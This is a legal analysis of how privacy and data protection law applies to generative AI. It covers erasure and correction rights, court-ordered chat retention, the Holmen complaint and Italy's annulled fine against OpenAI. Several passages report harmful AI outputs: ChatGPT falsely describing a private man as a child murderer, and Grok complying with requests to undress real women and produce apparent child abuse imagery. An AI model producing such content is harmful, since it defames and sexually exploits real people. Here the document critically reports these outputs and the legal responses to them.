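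What the CNIL expects of a developer depends on the sensitivity of the data, the risk to the person and the cost. In one of its examples, a public figure wants to be removed from a large language model that correctly describes the functions of public figures. The developer can in principle refuse, since retraining would be very expensive. In another, a model for insurers reveals the financial settlement of a man's claim, and the developer must in principle offer a solution. The translator's situation is closer to the second example, especially because of her epilepsy.

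In practice, companies let users delete their accounts and stored chats, and offer everyone else some form of suppression. Under the terms in force in late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic normally removed deleted conversations from their systems within about 30 days, with exceptions for legal and security reasons. Anthropic stated that it could not remove data from models it had already trained. OpenAI and Meta had forms for people who found their personal details in a chatbot's answers, and asked for the prompts that produced them. These forms help people who have already seen their details in an answer, but they are little use to the translator, who may never discover that her CV is in the training data.

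### Whether filtering is enough

Supporters of filtering can cite *Google Spain*, in which the CJEU made Google remove the newspaper's page from the results for one name but let it keep the page in its index. Costeja González was harmed because anyone could find the notices, and a good output filter prevents the same harm. Retraining would use a great deal of money and energy for one person's benefit, and as Bogen and colleagues show, it might not stop the output.

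The case for removal starts from Article 17, which requires a controller to erase data. A developer that filters the output still stores the data in the weights. An employee, a hacker or a customer with direct access can bypass the filter, and the recovery experiments show that they could recover the data. Article 17 lists no exception for cost. The CNIL weighs cost because many erasure requests depend on the right to object, which a controller can resist on compelling grounds. That reasoning does not fit data that the developer processed unlawfully from the start, because Article 17 then provides for no such balancing.

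The argument for removal is therefore stronger for the translator's epilepsy than for her address. If the data is fairly harmless, was collected lawfully, and is in a model that people can use only through the developer's own service, it is reasonable for the developer to use a tested filter and then delete the data before the next training run. Developers replace their models often, so she would not have to wait many years. But the developer has to train the new model from scratch, because the data may carry over if it builds on the old weights.

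Developers that publish their weights can't rely on a filter. They can release a clean version and ask people to delete the old one, as the CNIL recommends, but they can't make anyone comply. They therefore have a stronger reason than other developers to remove personal data before training.

### Court orders to keep chat logs

An American court can order a company to keep data that a user wants deleted. On 13 May 2025, in the copyright case brought by the New York Times and other publishers, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise delete. The publishers feared losing evidence, since people who had used ChatGPT to read articles without paying might delete their chats. The order covered the free version and most paid ones, but not ChatGPT Enterprise. A district judge upheld it in June.

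OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep the logs it had already saved. The court later ordered it to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and Judge Sidney Stein upheld that decision in January 2026.

The CCPA lets a business keep data to comply with a court order, so in California the duty to delete doesn't conflict with an order to preserve data. The GDPR's exception for legal obligations is narrower. It covers only EU and member state law, so an American order doesn't qualify. The exception for legal claims might apply, but only to data that the case needs, and it is hard to argue that a copyright dispute needs every deleted conversation of every European user. Article 48 also restricts handing over personal data because a foreign court demands it, unless an international agreement or another GDPR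 ground for the transfer applies.

A company that has been asked to delete logs but is under an American court order to preserve them can ask the court to narrow the order to certain dates, accounts or a random sample. Meanwhile, it should store the preserved logs separately, limit access to the lawyers and engineers who need them, and tell users that deletion is delayed. It should also keep the logs out of its training data, because an order to preserve evidence doesn't permit the company to train on it.

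## Model outputs about real people

People often ask a company to delete their data because of something its model produced. The model may have repeated a true private fact, made a false statement, or created a synthetic image of a real person. The available claims and what the complainant has to show differ in each case.

| Output | Main rights under the GDPR | What a complainant has to show there | Main claim in the United States |
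|---|---|---|---|
| **True private fact** | Objection and erasure; Article 9 if the fact is sensitive | The output is about them, with reasons if they object | Public disclosure of private facts: wide publicity, highly offensive, no legitimate public interest |
| **False statement** | Accuracy and rectification | The output is about them and is false | Defamation: a false statement of fact that someone else read, made with fault, and usually harm |
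| **Invented image** | Objection and erasure, plus national image rights | People can recognise them in it | Appropriation or right of publicity: use of their identity without consent; special laws cover intimate images |

In the EU, a person can complain to an authority without proving harm. To get compensation, they must also show that the breach caused them damage, as the CJEU held in a 2023 case against the Austrian postal service.

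### Private facts that are true

If a chatbot gives a stranger the home address of a translator in Lyon, the company running it needs a legal basis under the GDPR for that answer as well as for training the model. If the answer mentions her epilepsy, the company also needs an Article 9 exception. She doesn't have to prove that the model memorised anything.

The remedy still depends on where the address came from. It may come from the model's weights, a page the chatbot looked up while answering, or text the user pasted in, and she usually can't tell which. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles her to any available information about where the company got the data. If the chatbot found the address on a website, the company can stop using that page in answers about her, much as Google had to remove links from the results for Costeja González's name. If the address came from the weights, the company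 has to filter the output or retrain the model.

An American in her position would have a weaker case. Judges developed the claim for public disclosure of private facts with newspapers and broadcasters in mind, and one answer to one user is hardly wide publicity. She could argue that the chatbot would give the same answer to anyone who asked. Even then, disclosing an address alone may not be offensive enough, and the First Amendment generally protects publishing facts from public court records.

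### Accuracy and the right to rectification

The GDPR's accuracy principle applies whether or not anyone complains. Article 16 also gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed. A person can require the company to restrict its use of the data while it checks the data's accuracy, as they can while it considers an objection.

The complainant has to give some evidence that the statement is false. In 2022 the CJEU considered a request to Google from two people who said articles in its search results were inaccurate. It held that they had to provide the evidence one could reasonably expect of them, but did not need a court judgment first. By analogy, a man whom a chatbot calls a convicted thief could send a certificate showing he has no criminal record. Someone falsely accused of an affair would find the accusation much harder to disprove.

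Correcting a model is also harder than correcting a database, where a clerk can overwrite one field. In April 2024, noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could block answers about the person but could not correct the date alone. Developers now have better options, such as letting the chatbot search the web before it answers. For private people with little online presence, it is safer to train the model to say it doesn't know who they are.

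Since 2023, the CCPA has given consumers the right to correct inaccurate personal information. The exclusion for publicly available information, which covers most scraped data, shouldn't apply to a conviction that a model invents, because nobody published it. The company could argue that it does not hold the false statement anywhere. California's 2024 amendment on AI systems that can output personal information weakens that argument, but it does not settle whether a model "holds" a statement it makes up.

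### The complaint for Arve Hjalmar Holmen

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role and no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, whose bodies had been found in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. It added that he had tried to kill a third son and was serving 21 years in prison. The story was false, but Holmen is from Trondheim and has three sons, and the age gap between the sons was close to the real one.

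noyb (2025) filed a complaint for him with Norway's data protection authority on 20 March 2025. It relied only on the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d). noyb asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the output and adjust the model so that it gives accurate results about Holmen, to restrict the processing of his data in the meantime, and to consider a fine. Holmen had already written to OpenAI himself and, according to the complaint, received a template reply.

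OpenAI said the answer came from an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since updated its models, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. noyb accepts that newer versions, which can search the web, are less likely to repeat the story, but objects that the original conversation still exists.

The two sides also disagreed about which authority should decide. noyb directed the complaint at OpenAI's American company and argued that the Dublin office mainly handled sales, so Norway could act on its own. But by 30 June 2025, Ireland's DPC had become the lead authority. noyb still listed the case as pending about 20 months after filing it.

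Other complaints about OpenAI have also moved slowly. One that the Dutch authority received in October 2023 did not reach Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) until April 2024, and the DPC (2025) recorded its settlement in May 2025. The Cross-Border Data Forum suggests that the creation of OpenAI's Irish company may have absorbed or frozen proceedings in other countries, because national authorities should hand ongoing cases to the lead authority.

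### Whether a prediction is a factual claim

A language model continues text with likely words. The model had probably learned little or nothing about Holmen, but web pages that introduce a private person by full name are often about crimes, so a crime story was a plausible continuation. Developers can argue that such text is a statistical product and not a factual claim about the real man.

EU law gives some support to the argument that a model's false statements about people are not inaccurate data under the GDPR. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about an accountancy trainee's exam script, the CJEU held that the accuracy of data depends on its purpose. Wrong answers in an exam are accurate data because they record what the candidate knew. A developer could say by analogy that a model's purpose is to produce fluent text. In preliminary conclusions from May 2024, an EDPB taskforce on ChatGPT accepted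 that the purpose of training was not necessarily to provide accurate information. But it also found that users are likely to take the answers as accurate, including those about individuals.

Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026) proposed a more useful test that treats an invented statement as personal data if it appears factual but not if it appears fictional. If a user asks for a crime novel and the murderer happens to share Holmen's name, no sensible reader would take the story as fact about him. But Holmen asked "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" and got a biography with a place, a date and a prison sentence. The form of the answer should count for more than the way the software produced it. The GDPR's right to rectification would also make little sense if false information could never be personal data.

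#### What a disclaimer achieves

OpenAI warns users that its output may not accurately describe real people. noyb treats this as an admission that the model cannot comply with the GDPR's accuracy principle. That goes too far, because the GDPR requires reasonable steps, not perfection. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's defamatory AI hallucinations* reports noyb's stronger argument, that a company can't publish falsehoods and fix them by adding a small notice. The EDPB taskforce likewise thought that warnings help with transparency but don't satisfy the duty of accuracy. The warning is also lost when someone copies the answer into an email.

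Disclaimers help developers much more in American defamation cases. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The judge relied partly on the warnings, but also noted that the journalist had the real court document and soon realised the summary was wrong. Walters also had not shown negligence or any loss. The developer would have a much harder case to defend if an employer rejected a job applicant because of such an answer.

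In September 2025 Germany's Hamburg Regional Court issued an interim order against xAI, holding it responsible for a false statement generated by Grok that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money.

American defamation law requires that someone other than the victim saw the statement, a condition the GDPR does not have. Holmen asked the question himself, so he would probably lose a defamation case in an American court.

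### Grok's pictures of real people

From late December 2025, users of X could ask Grok to alter a photograph of a real person, and many asked it to undress women or put them in bikinis. According to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*, users took ordinary photos that people had posted online, and the targets included celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors. Because users supplied the pictures, a woman could be targeted even if no developer had trained on a photograph of her.

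Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that at least 23,000 of the images were child sexual abuse material. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated that number from a sample. It is an estimate of sexualised images that appeared to show children, and a court might not find all of them illegal.

In January 2026 X first limited image generation to paying users and then announced that it would stop Grok from editing real people into revealing clothing. The problem did not end there. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that still found such material. The main official cases and lawsuits are these:

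| Date (2026) | Who acted | Against | Legal basis or demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| **January** | Ofcom, the UK's media regulator | X | Online Safety Act |
| **26 January** | European Commission | X | Digital Services Act (DSA) |
| **3 February** | UK Information Commissioner's Office | X and xAI | UK data protection law |
| **17 February** | Ireland's DPC | X | GDPR |
| **July** | Jess Asato, a British MP | xAI | High Court order for permanent safeguards |
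| **23 November** | Attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon | Several of Elon Musk's companies | Harm to consumers through Grok's design |

Ofcom can impose a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The data protection cases bear on invented images generally, because they rest on the premise that a picture of something that never happened can be personal data about the person in it. That must be right, since the face makes the person identifiable and the picture conveys something about them. Zero Day Diary's *EDPB backs global privacy statement on AI-generated imagery* (2026) reports that 61 data protection authorities issued a joint statement on realistic images made without the subject's knowledge or consent.

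The DSA requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, although X had built it into the platform. One report rated the spread of child abuse material a low risk. According to internal documents, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users. The Commission's investigation was still open on 3 December 2026.

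In newer American cases, the attorneys general of two states sued X and SpaceX, now its parent company, over sexualized images (Barmann, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*, 2026). They argue that Musk's businesses avoided safeguards when they designed and launched Grok (AsiaOne, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images*, 2026). The suits also allege that Grok's "spicy mode" was built to produce nudity (Scripps News, *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*, 2026).

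### The EU's ban on "nudification"

The EU responded with a new prohibition in the AI Act, which *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added on 8 July 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms that it took effect on 2 December 2026. Article 5(1)(ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without the person's explicit consent to that generation or manipulation. Article 5(1)(bb) covers child sexual abuse material.

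The ban binds a provider, meaning a company that puts a system on the market or into service, in either of two situations:

- Producing such material is the system's intended purpose.
- Producing it is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

The recitals list possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering requests and outputs. Providers may still develop models that can produce nudity. A system intended for intimate images of real people must have a reliable way to collect and prove their consent.

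The regulation defines intimate parts narrowly, as the genitals, pubic area and anus, and exposed buttocks or female breasts. The recitals expressly exclude realistic, partially nude pictures that reveal none of these and show no sexual activity. Many of the Grok pictures that caused the outcry, such as those of women in ordinary bikinis, would therefore fall outside the new ban. The people in them can still rely on the GDPR and national image rights, which the regulation does not affect.

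The ban on using such systems is also limited to "deployers", a term the AI Act defines to exclude people acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity. This makes it narrower than Stanciuc (2026) describes in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, which says the ban covers anyone who uses an app for this purpose. A teenager who uses such an app at home on a classmate's photograph is therefore probably outside the AI Act, though not outside criminal law. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to make it a crime by June 2027 to create and publish sexually explicit deepfakes without consent where this is likely to cause serious harm.

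Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two applies (Jarovsky 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Many nudification services are probably small, and one with a turnover of €2 million would risk a fine of at most €140,000.

Enforcement has barely begun. Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU the day after the EU ban on them took effect (NewsIreland.EU, *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online*, 2026). The Commission has asked Google, Apple and Meta how the apps reach users through their services. It is also consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027 (Techkoll, *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag*, 2026). In June, one national regulator told Tech Policy Press that the division of work between national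 authorities and the EU's AI Office was not yet fully defined (*EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*).

The Commission supervises AI Act compliance for AI systems embedded in very large platforms, as Grok is in X. The Act's recitals make the platform's risk assessment under the Digital Services Act (DSA) the starting point, but X's reports left Grok out. The Commission can still investigate directly under the AI Act.

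The US federal Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

### Publicity and likeness rights

Most pictures of real people are not sexual, and Americans rely mainly on state law for claims over these. Appropriation is a privacy claim that protects anyone whose name or likeness another person uses for their own benefit. The right of publicity protects the commercial value of an identity and matters most to celebrities. California's statute covers knowingly using a person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness without consent on products or in advertising, and it provides for damages of at least $750. New York has had a similar law since 1903.

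Imitating a person's voice can be enough to support a legal claim. In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), Bette Midler won an appeal after an advertising agency hired another singer to copy her voice for a car commercial. The same reasoning extends easily to cloned voices. In July 2025, a federal judge in New York let two voice actors continue with claims under the state's likeness law against Lovo, which they accused of selling AI copies of their voices.

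These rights are much less useful against the developer of a general image generator. If the model happens to draw a face that resembles a nurse in Fresno, nobody has used her identity. If a user asks for a picture of a named actor endorsing a diet pill, the user has clearly appropriated the actor's likeness, but the developer may have known nothing about it. The First Amendment also protects news, satire and works that transform a likeness into something new. Tennessee addressed this gap in 2024 with the ELVIS Act, which can make a company liable for offering a tool whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without permission. A general-purpose generator would seldom meet that condition.

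Several European countries have protected people's images for much longer. Under a German statute of 1907, publishing a portrait normally requires the consent of the person in it, subject to exceptions such as news about public figures. France protects images through the right to private life in its Civil Code. Newer proposals deal with imitation specifically:

- **Denmark.** In 2025 the government proposed to amend the Copyright Act so that people could have realistic digital imitations of their appearance or voice taken down, with exceptions for parody and satire. The protection would last for 50 years after death. The planned starting date was 31 March 2026, and anyone who wants to rely on the law should check its current status.
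- **Italy.** Since October 2025 it has been a crime to harm someone by distributing AI-made or AI-altered images, video or voice recordings of them without consent, if the material could mislead people about whether it is genuine. The penalty is one to five years in prison.

Both approaches target distribution, so they do little about a picture that its maker never shares. Neither restricts training on photographs.

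### The developer and the person who wrote the prompt

Responsibility depends largely on who contributed the unlawful element. Holmen asked a neutral question and ChatGPT's answer falsely described him as a murderer, so only the company is to blame. A user who uploads a colleague's photograph and asks for her clothes to be removed chooses the victim and intends the result. In that case, the company is responsible for offering a tool that complied.

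xAI and X put the emphasis on users. X's Safety account stated in January 2026 that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. In July xAI brought its first lawsuit against a user, accusing a man in South Carolina of making child sexual abuse material with Grok. At the same time it was defending suits that blamed the company itself, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. Asato's claim in the High Court tests the developer's side of the question, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*.

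Suing users is legitimate, but it does not address the criticism of the model's design. Thousands of people made the same kind of request, so the outcome was foreseeable, and the provider could easily have stopped most of them by making the model refuse. The EU's new ban accordingly gives providers and deployers separate duties, so neither can avoid responsibility by blaming the other.

Under the GDPR, the personal-use exemption may cover a user who keeps a picture at home. The CJEU held in *Lindqvist* in 2003 that it doesn't cover one who posts it publicly. The platform can be responsible as well. On 2 December 2025 the CJEU held that a hosting provider may be a joint controller with the person who places an advertisement if it exerts a decisive influence over the processing for its own purposes. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2026), the provider can't then avoid the GDPR by relying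 on the liability exemption for neutral intermediaries. That case concerned advertisements, but X's position is arguably weaker, because its own tool made the pictures it hosted.

American developers may invoke Section 230, a 1996 statute that protects online services from most liability for information that someone else provides. The statute fits a forum that hosts a user's post much better than a chatbot that composes its own answer. A developer could argue that the user's prompt provided the information, but that is more plausible when a model edits a picture on request than when it invents a biography.

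A victim who did not write the prompt can't show whether the user asked for the picture or the model produced it without such a request, because only the user and the company know what the prompt was. She should save the image, its web address and the date, and immediately ask the company to preserve the conversation, since companies normally erase deleted chats within weeks.

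## Penalties and the fate of unlawfully trained models

If a developer had no legal basis for training a model, data protection authorities can fine it, temporarily restrict its processing, or order it to erase the data it processed unlawfully. Under Opinion 28/2024, if erasing only part of a dataset isn't possible, they can order the deletion of the whole dataset, the model, or both. They don't need a request from anyone whose data was used. The order must be proportionate, so an authority considers the risk to people, the gravity of the breach, the amount of data, and whether deletion is technically and financially feasible. It may accept retraining instead. As of December 2026, no EU authority appears to have ordered the deletion of a large generative model.

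### Three scenarios for later use

Unlawful training does not automatically make every later use of the model unlawful. The EDPB distinguishes three scenarios, all involving training without a legal basis, for example when a developer trains on posts from a patients' forum although it could not pass the balancing test. It does not consider other breaches, such as failing to inform people.

If the developer runs its own health chatbot on the model, and the model can still reproduce members' posts, an order to delete those posts also stops the developer from processing them in the chatbot. Without such an order, the authority must decide whether training the model and running the chatbot are separate purposes, and how far the unlawful training affects the later use. If the developer relies on legitimate interest to run the chatbot, the unlawful training counts against it in the balancing test,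 for instance because members would not have expected a chatbot to use their posts.

A private clinic might instead buy the model and run it on its own servers to answer patients' questions. The clinic is then also a controller and has to show that its own processing is lawful. The developer's breach matters to the clinic mainly because the clinic should have checked for it before buying the model.

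In the third scenario, the developer uses the forum posts to train a small program that only sorts a clinic's emails into appointments, prescriptions and bills, and thorough tests find no trace of any forum member. If the program meets the EDPB's strict test for anonymity, the GDPR doesn't apply to it, and the unlawful training should not affect its later use. The emails are still personal data, but the clinic can process them lawfully even though the developer used the forum posts unlawfully.

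#### Does anonymisation launder unlawful data?

The obvious criticism of the third scenario is that a developer can obtain the posts unlawfully, remove the traces and keep a valuable product, while a competitor that paid volunteers for similar texts has higher costs.

According to the EDPB, authorities can still act against the original training and against the anonymisation, which is itself processing of personal data. However, the GDPR lets them order the erasure of personal data, and an anonymous model contains none, so an order to delete the model would be open to challenge. A fine is the more realistic penalty, but if it is smaller than the model's value, it is in effect a price for using the data.

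The criticism is therefore right about the incentive, but it applies mainly to narrow programs like the email sorter, since few large language models could pass the anonymity test. The GDPR also exists to protect people, not fair competition, and a model that reveals nothing about the forum's members no longer threatens their privacy. The EDPB mentions in a footnote a stricter rule in Italy, whose data protection code bans the use of unlawfully processed data. It is unclear whether that ban extends to a model that no longer contains the data.

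### Checks before building on someone else's model

A company that acquires a model should assess whether the developer trained it unlawfully. The EDPB wants it to consider where the data came from (a data breach, for example) and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. If such a finding is public, the company can't credibly say it didn't know. The checks should be more thorough if the company's use of the model creates greater risks for people in the training data. A clinic that offers the public a model trained on patients' posts has to investigate more than a furniture shop that uses a general model to draft product descriptions.

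If the company relies on legitimate interest, it must also weigh the developer's breach in its own balancing test. The severity of the breach matters, and so do protections that the company can't remove. A permanently built-in filter helps more than one that staff can switch off. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must declare that their systems comply with EU data protection law. Authorities can take this declaration into account, but it does not prove compliance.

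In practice, a company depends on what the developer discloses. A sensible file would contain:

- the developer's list of sources, or its Californian training-data summary if there is nothing better
- its explanation of the legal basis
- the results of its extraction tests
- a dated search for decisions against it

Authorities have made very few final decisions about training, so the search will usually find nothing, which is weak evidence that the training was lawful. But the EDPB emphasises existing findings, so a company that asks these questions and gets plausible answers will probably have done enough for now. It should also require the developer by contract to report any deletion order and supply a replacement model. Article 19 of the GDPR may already require the developer to report the erasure, but it doesn't entitle the company to a replacement.

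### Italy's case against OpenAI

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, brought the best-known European case over a generative AI model. On 20 March 2023, a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed the names, email addresses and some card details of paid subscribers. On 30 March, the Garante's president ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked access there.

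The bug prompted the inquiry, but the Garante also suspected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training, had not informed the people whose data it used, gave false information about people, and did not check users' ages.

On 11 April the Garante offered to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions. *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the Garante's later decision on the fine, lists them in full. OpenAI had to publish a notice about training for users and non-users, and let both groups object. It had to correct false statements about people or, if that was technically impossible, delete their data. It had to use consent or legitimate interest as the legal basis for training, rather than its contract with users. The other conditions included an age check and an information campaign in the Italian media.

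OpenAI replied on 28 April that it had met the conditions due by then, although it was still researching how to correct false statements. It chose legitimate interest as its legal basis, and ChatGPT returned to Italy about four weeks after the order. The information campaign caused a new dispute. The conditions required OpenAI to agree the content with the Garante beforehand, but it arranged an interview with its chief technology officer and placed notices in two newspapers without doing so.

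#### What the fine was for

In a decision made on 2 November 2024 and published on 20 December, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online. *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* (Chiara, 2025) puts the fine at 1.58% of OpenAI's worldwide turnover in 2023, which implies a turnover of about €950 million and a legal maximum fine of about €38 million.

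The decision did not hold that legitimate interest was the wrong basis for training. The Garante found that OpenAI could not prove it had chosen any basis before it launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The first draft of its impact assessment dated from 24 February 2023, almost three months later. The Garante also found that OpenAI had:

- reported the data breach only to the Irish authority
- told people too little about training
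- lacked age checks until the end of March 2023
- failed to carry out the information campaign as ordered

The Garante regarded two questions as continuing matters and left them to Ireland's DPC, which had become OpenAI's lead authority on 15 February 2024. One was whether legitimate interest could justify the training, and the other was whether ChatGPT's false statements about people broke the accuracy principle. The decision could therefore only ever have given other developers limited guidance. OpenAI said during the inquiry that 99% of its pre-training data came from public sources such as Common Crawl, but the Garante never decided whether using that data was lawful.

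#### Why the court annulled it

OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. In March 2025 the court in Rome suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and on 18 March 2026 it annulled the whole decision. The court addressed only OpenAI's first ground, that the Garante was no longer the competent authority, and did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

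Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, the authority in the country where a company has its main or only EU establishment leads cases about processing that affects several countries. The GDPR has no rule for a company that acquires its first EU establishment during a case. The judge, Damiana Colla, followed a 2019 EDPB opinion, under which the open case passes to the new lead authority unless the original authority has already made its final decision. The DPC had recognised OpenAI's Irish establishment almost nine months before the Garante imposed the fine.

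The Garante argued that only continuing breaches had to go to Ireland, and that it could still punish those that had ended earlier. It cited the EDPB's statement that the problem "mainly" concerns continuing breaches. The judge read "mainly" as describing the most common cases without excluding others. She added that the Garante's approach would make an authority's powers depend on a disputed point about the breach itself, and could divide one company's case between countries. OpenAI's case had been divided in this way because the Garante sent only part of the file to Dublin, while other authorities had handed over their cases.

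*Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), a legal critique of the judgment, argues that the court never showed how Ireland could gain power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an establishment there. If Ireland has no such power, nobody can punish the breaches from ChatGPT's launch. Any foreign developer under investigation could then end the case by opening an EU office shortly before a fine. The critique suggests that the EU's Court of Justice may need to settle the question.

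In *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026), the law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the DPC to take over the allegations. The EDPB's 2019 opinion supports this, because under it a transferred case continues with the new lead authority. The critics are right, however, that the opinion doesn't explain where that authority gets its power over conduct that has already ended. This gap is a real risk until the DPC uses the power and a court agrees that it can.

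The court published its full reasons on 28 May 2026, according to PPC Land (2026). The Garante could have appealed to Italy's Court of Cassation, but no appeal had been reported by early December 2026. The DPC does not appear to have announced a decision on ChatGPT's launch.

### Replika and DeepSeek

The Garante has also acted against Luka, the American developer of the virtual companion app Replika. It restricted the app's use of Italians' data in February 2023 and announced a €5 million fine in May 2025, when Luka's appeal was pending. The EDPB's summary of the case lists breaches of the rules on legal bases, transparency and data minimisation, along with missing safeguards. The Garante ordered Luka to bring its processing into line with the GDPR, but left the legality of the model's training to a separate inquiry. The OpenAI judgment would help Luka only if the company had gained a recognised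 EU establishment before the Garante's final decision.

Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, received a smaller fine of €158,000, according to Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati*.

The Garante blocked DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, instead of fining it. On 30 January 2025 it restricted the processing of Italian users' data by the two companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot, which had told it that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The block was still in force in March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). About a dozen European authorities were investigating DeepSeek that year. The block covers the chatbot service but has little effect on the model, because DeepSeek has published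 the weights of its main models and anyone in Italy can download them from another site.

### American orders to delete algorithms

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, has gone further than European authorities in making companies delete models. Since 2019, some of its settlements over unfair or deceptive business practices have required companies to delete algorithms as well as data. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement, by analogy with orders to give up illegal profits.

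The first case concerned Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had illegally collected data from Facebook users. The FTC ordered the company to delete any algorithm derived even partly from that data. The company had already gone bankrupt, so the order had little practical effect.

The FTC's January 2021 case against Everalbum, a photo storage app, was a more significant test. The company had kept photographs from people who deactivated their accounts and used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The FTC gave it 90 days to delete "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" the wrongly obtained data, as the law firm Mintz (2024) reports. According to Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*, the reasoning is that a model's abilities come from its training data, so a company that deletes only the photographs keeps part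 of what it gained from them.

Later settlements extended the remedy. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built on data that its app Kurbo had collected from children without their parents' consent. In December 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete shoppers' photographs and the algorithms derived from them, after its face recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.

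#### OkCupid and Clarifai

The FTC's settlement with the dating site OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas on 30 March 2026 suggests that the agency has become more reluctant. The FTC alleged that OkCupid had given users' photographs and location information to an outside company, contrary to its privacy promises. Inside Privacy reports that the recipient was Clarifai, in which one of OkCupid's founders had invested. The settlement prohibits OkCupid and Match from misrepresenting their privacy practices. They paid no penalty because the FTC cannot fine companies for this type of violation (Global Dating Insights, 2026).

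Clarifai certified on 7 April that it had deleted about 3 million photographs and the face recognition models trained on them, although the FTC had not accused it of wrongdoing. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that Clarifai received the photographs in 2014, so the models existed for up to 12 years. An owner probably loses little by deleting a face recognition model that old.

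On the day of the settlement, FTC Commissioner Mark Meador said that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme" measures but that all options remained available, Law360 reported.

The FTC's approach is also harder to apply to web scraping than to these cases. Everalbum and OkCupid had customers they could deceive, but a developer that scrapes a page has usually promised nothing to the person on it. The FTC would therefore have to show that the scraping was unfair, which requires substantial harm that people could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

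### Why private suits over scraped text often fail

Because the CCPA gives individuals no right to sue over training, Americans have used older claims such as invasion of privacy, negligence and unjust enrichment. In federal court, they must also show a concrete injury to have standing.

The Supreme Court applied this requirement strictly in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). A credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The 1,853 people whose false reports it had sent to other businesses could claim damages, but the other 6,332 could not, because the label had stayed in the agency's files and harmed nobody. A person whose forum post is in a training set has a similar difficulty unless the model reproduces the post for someone. Tests of whether a model was trained on a particular text are weak, so many people can't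 even prove that a developer used their post.

Programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over the coding assistant Copilot. In 2023 a federal judge in California dismissed their privacy claims because they had not identified the private information involved.

Two much broader class actions accused OpenAI and Google of taking the personal data of millions of people from the web. In May 2024 Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed the OpenAI complaint, which was about 200 pages long and combined legal claims with general objections to AI. Another judge dismissed the first Google complaint that June, and the plaintiffs continued with copyright claims only. Neither court decided whether scraping people's posts violated their privacy.

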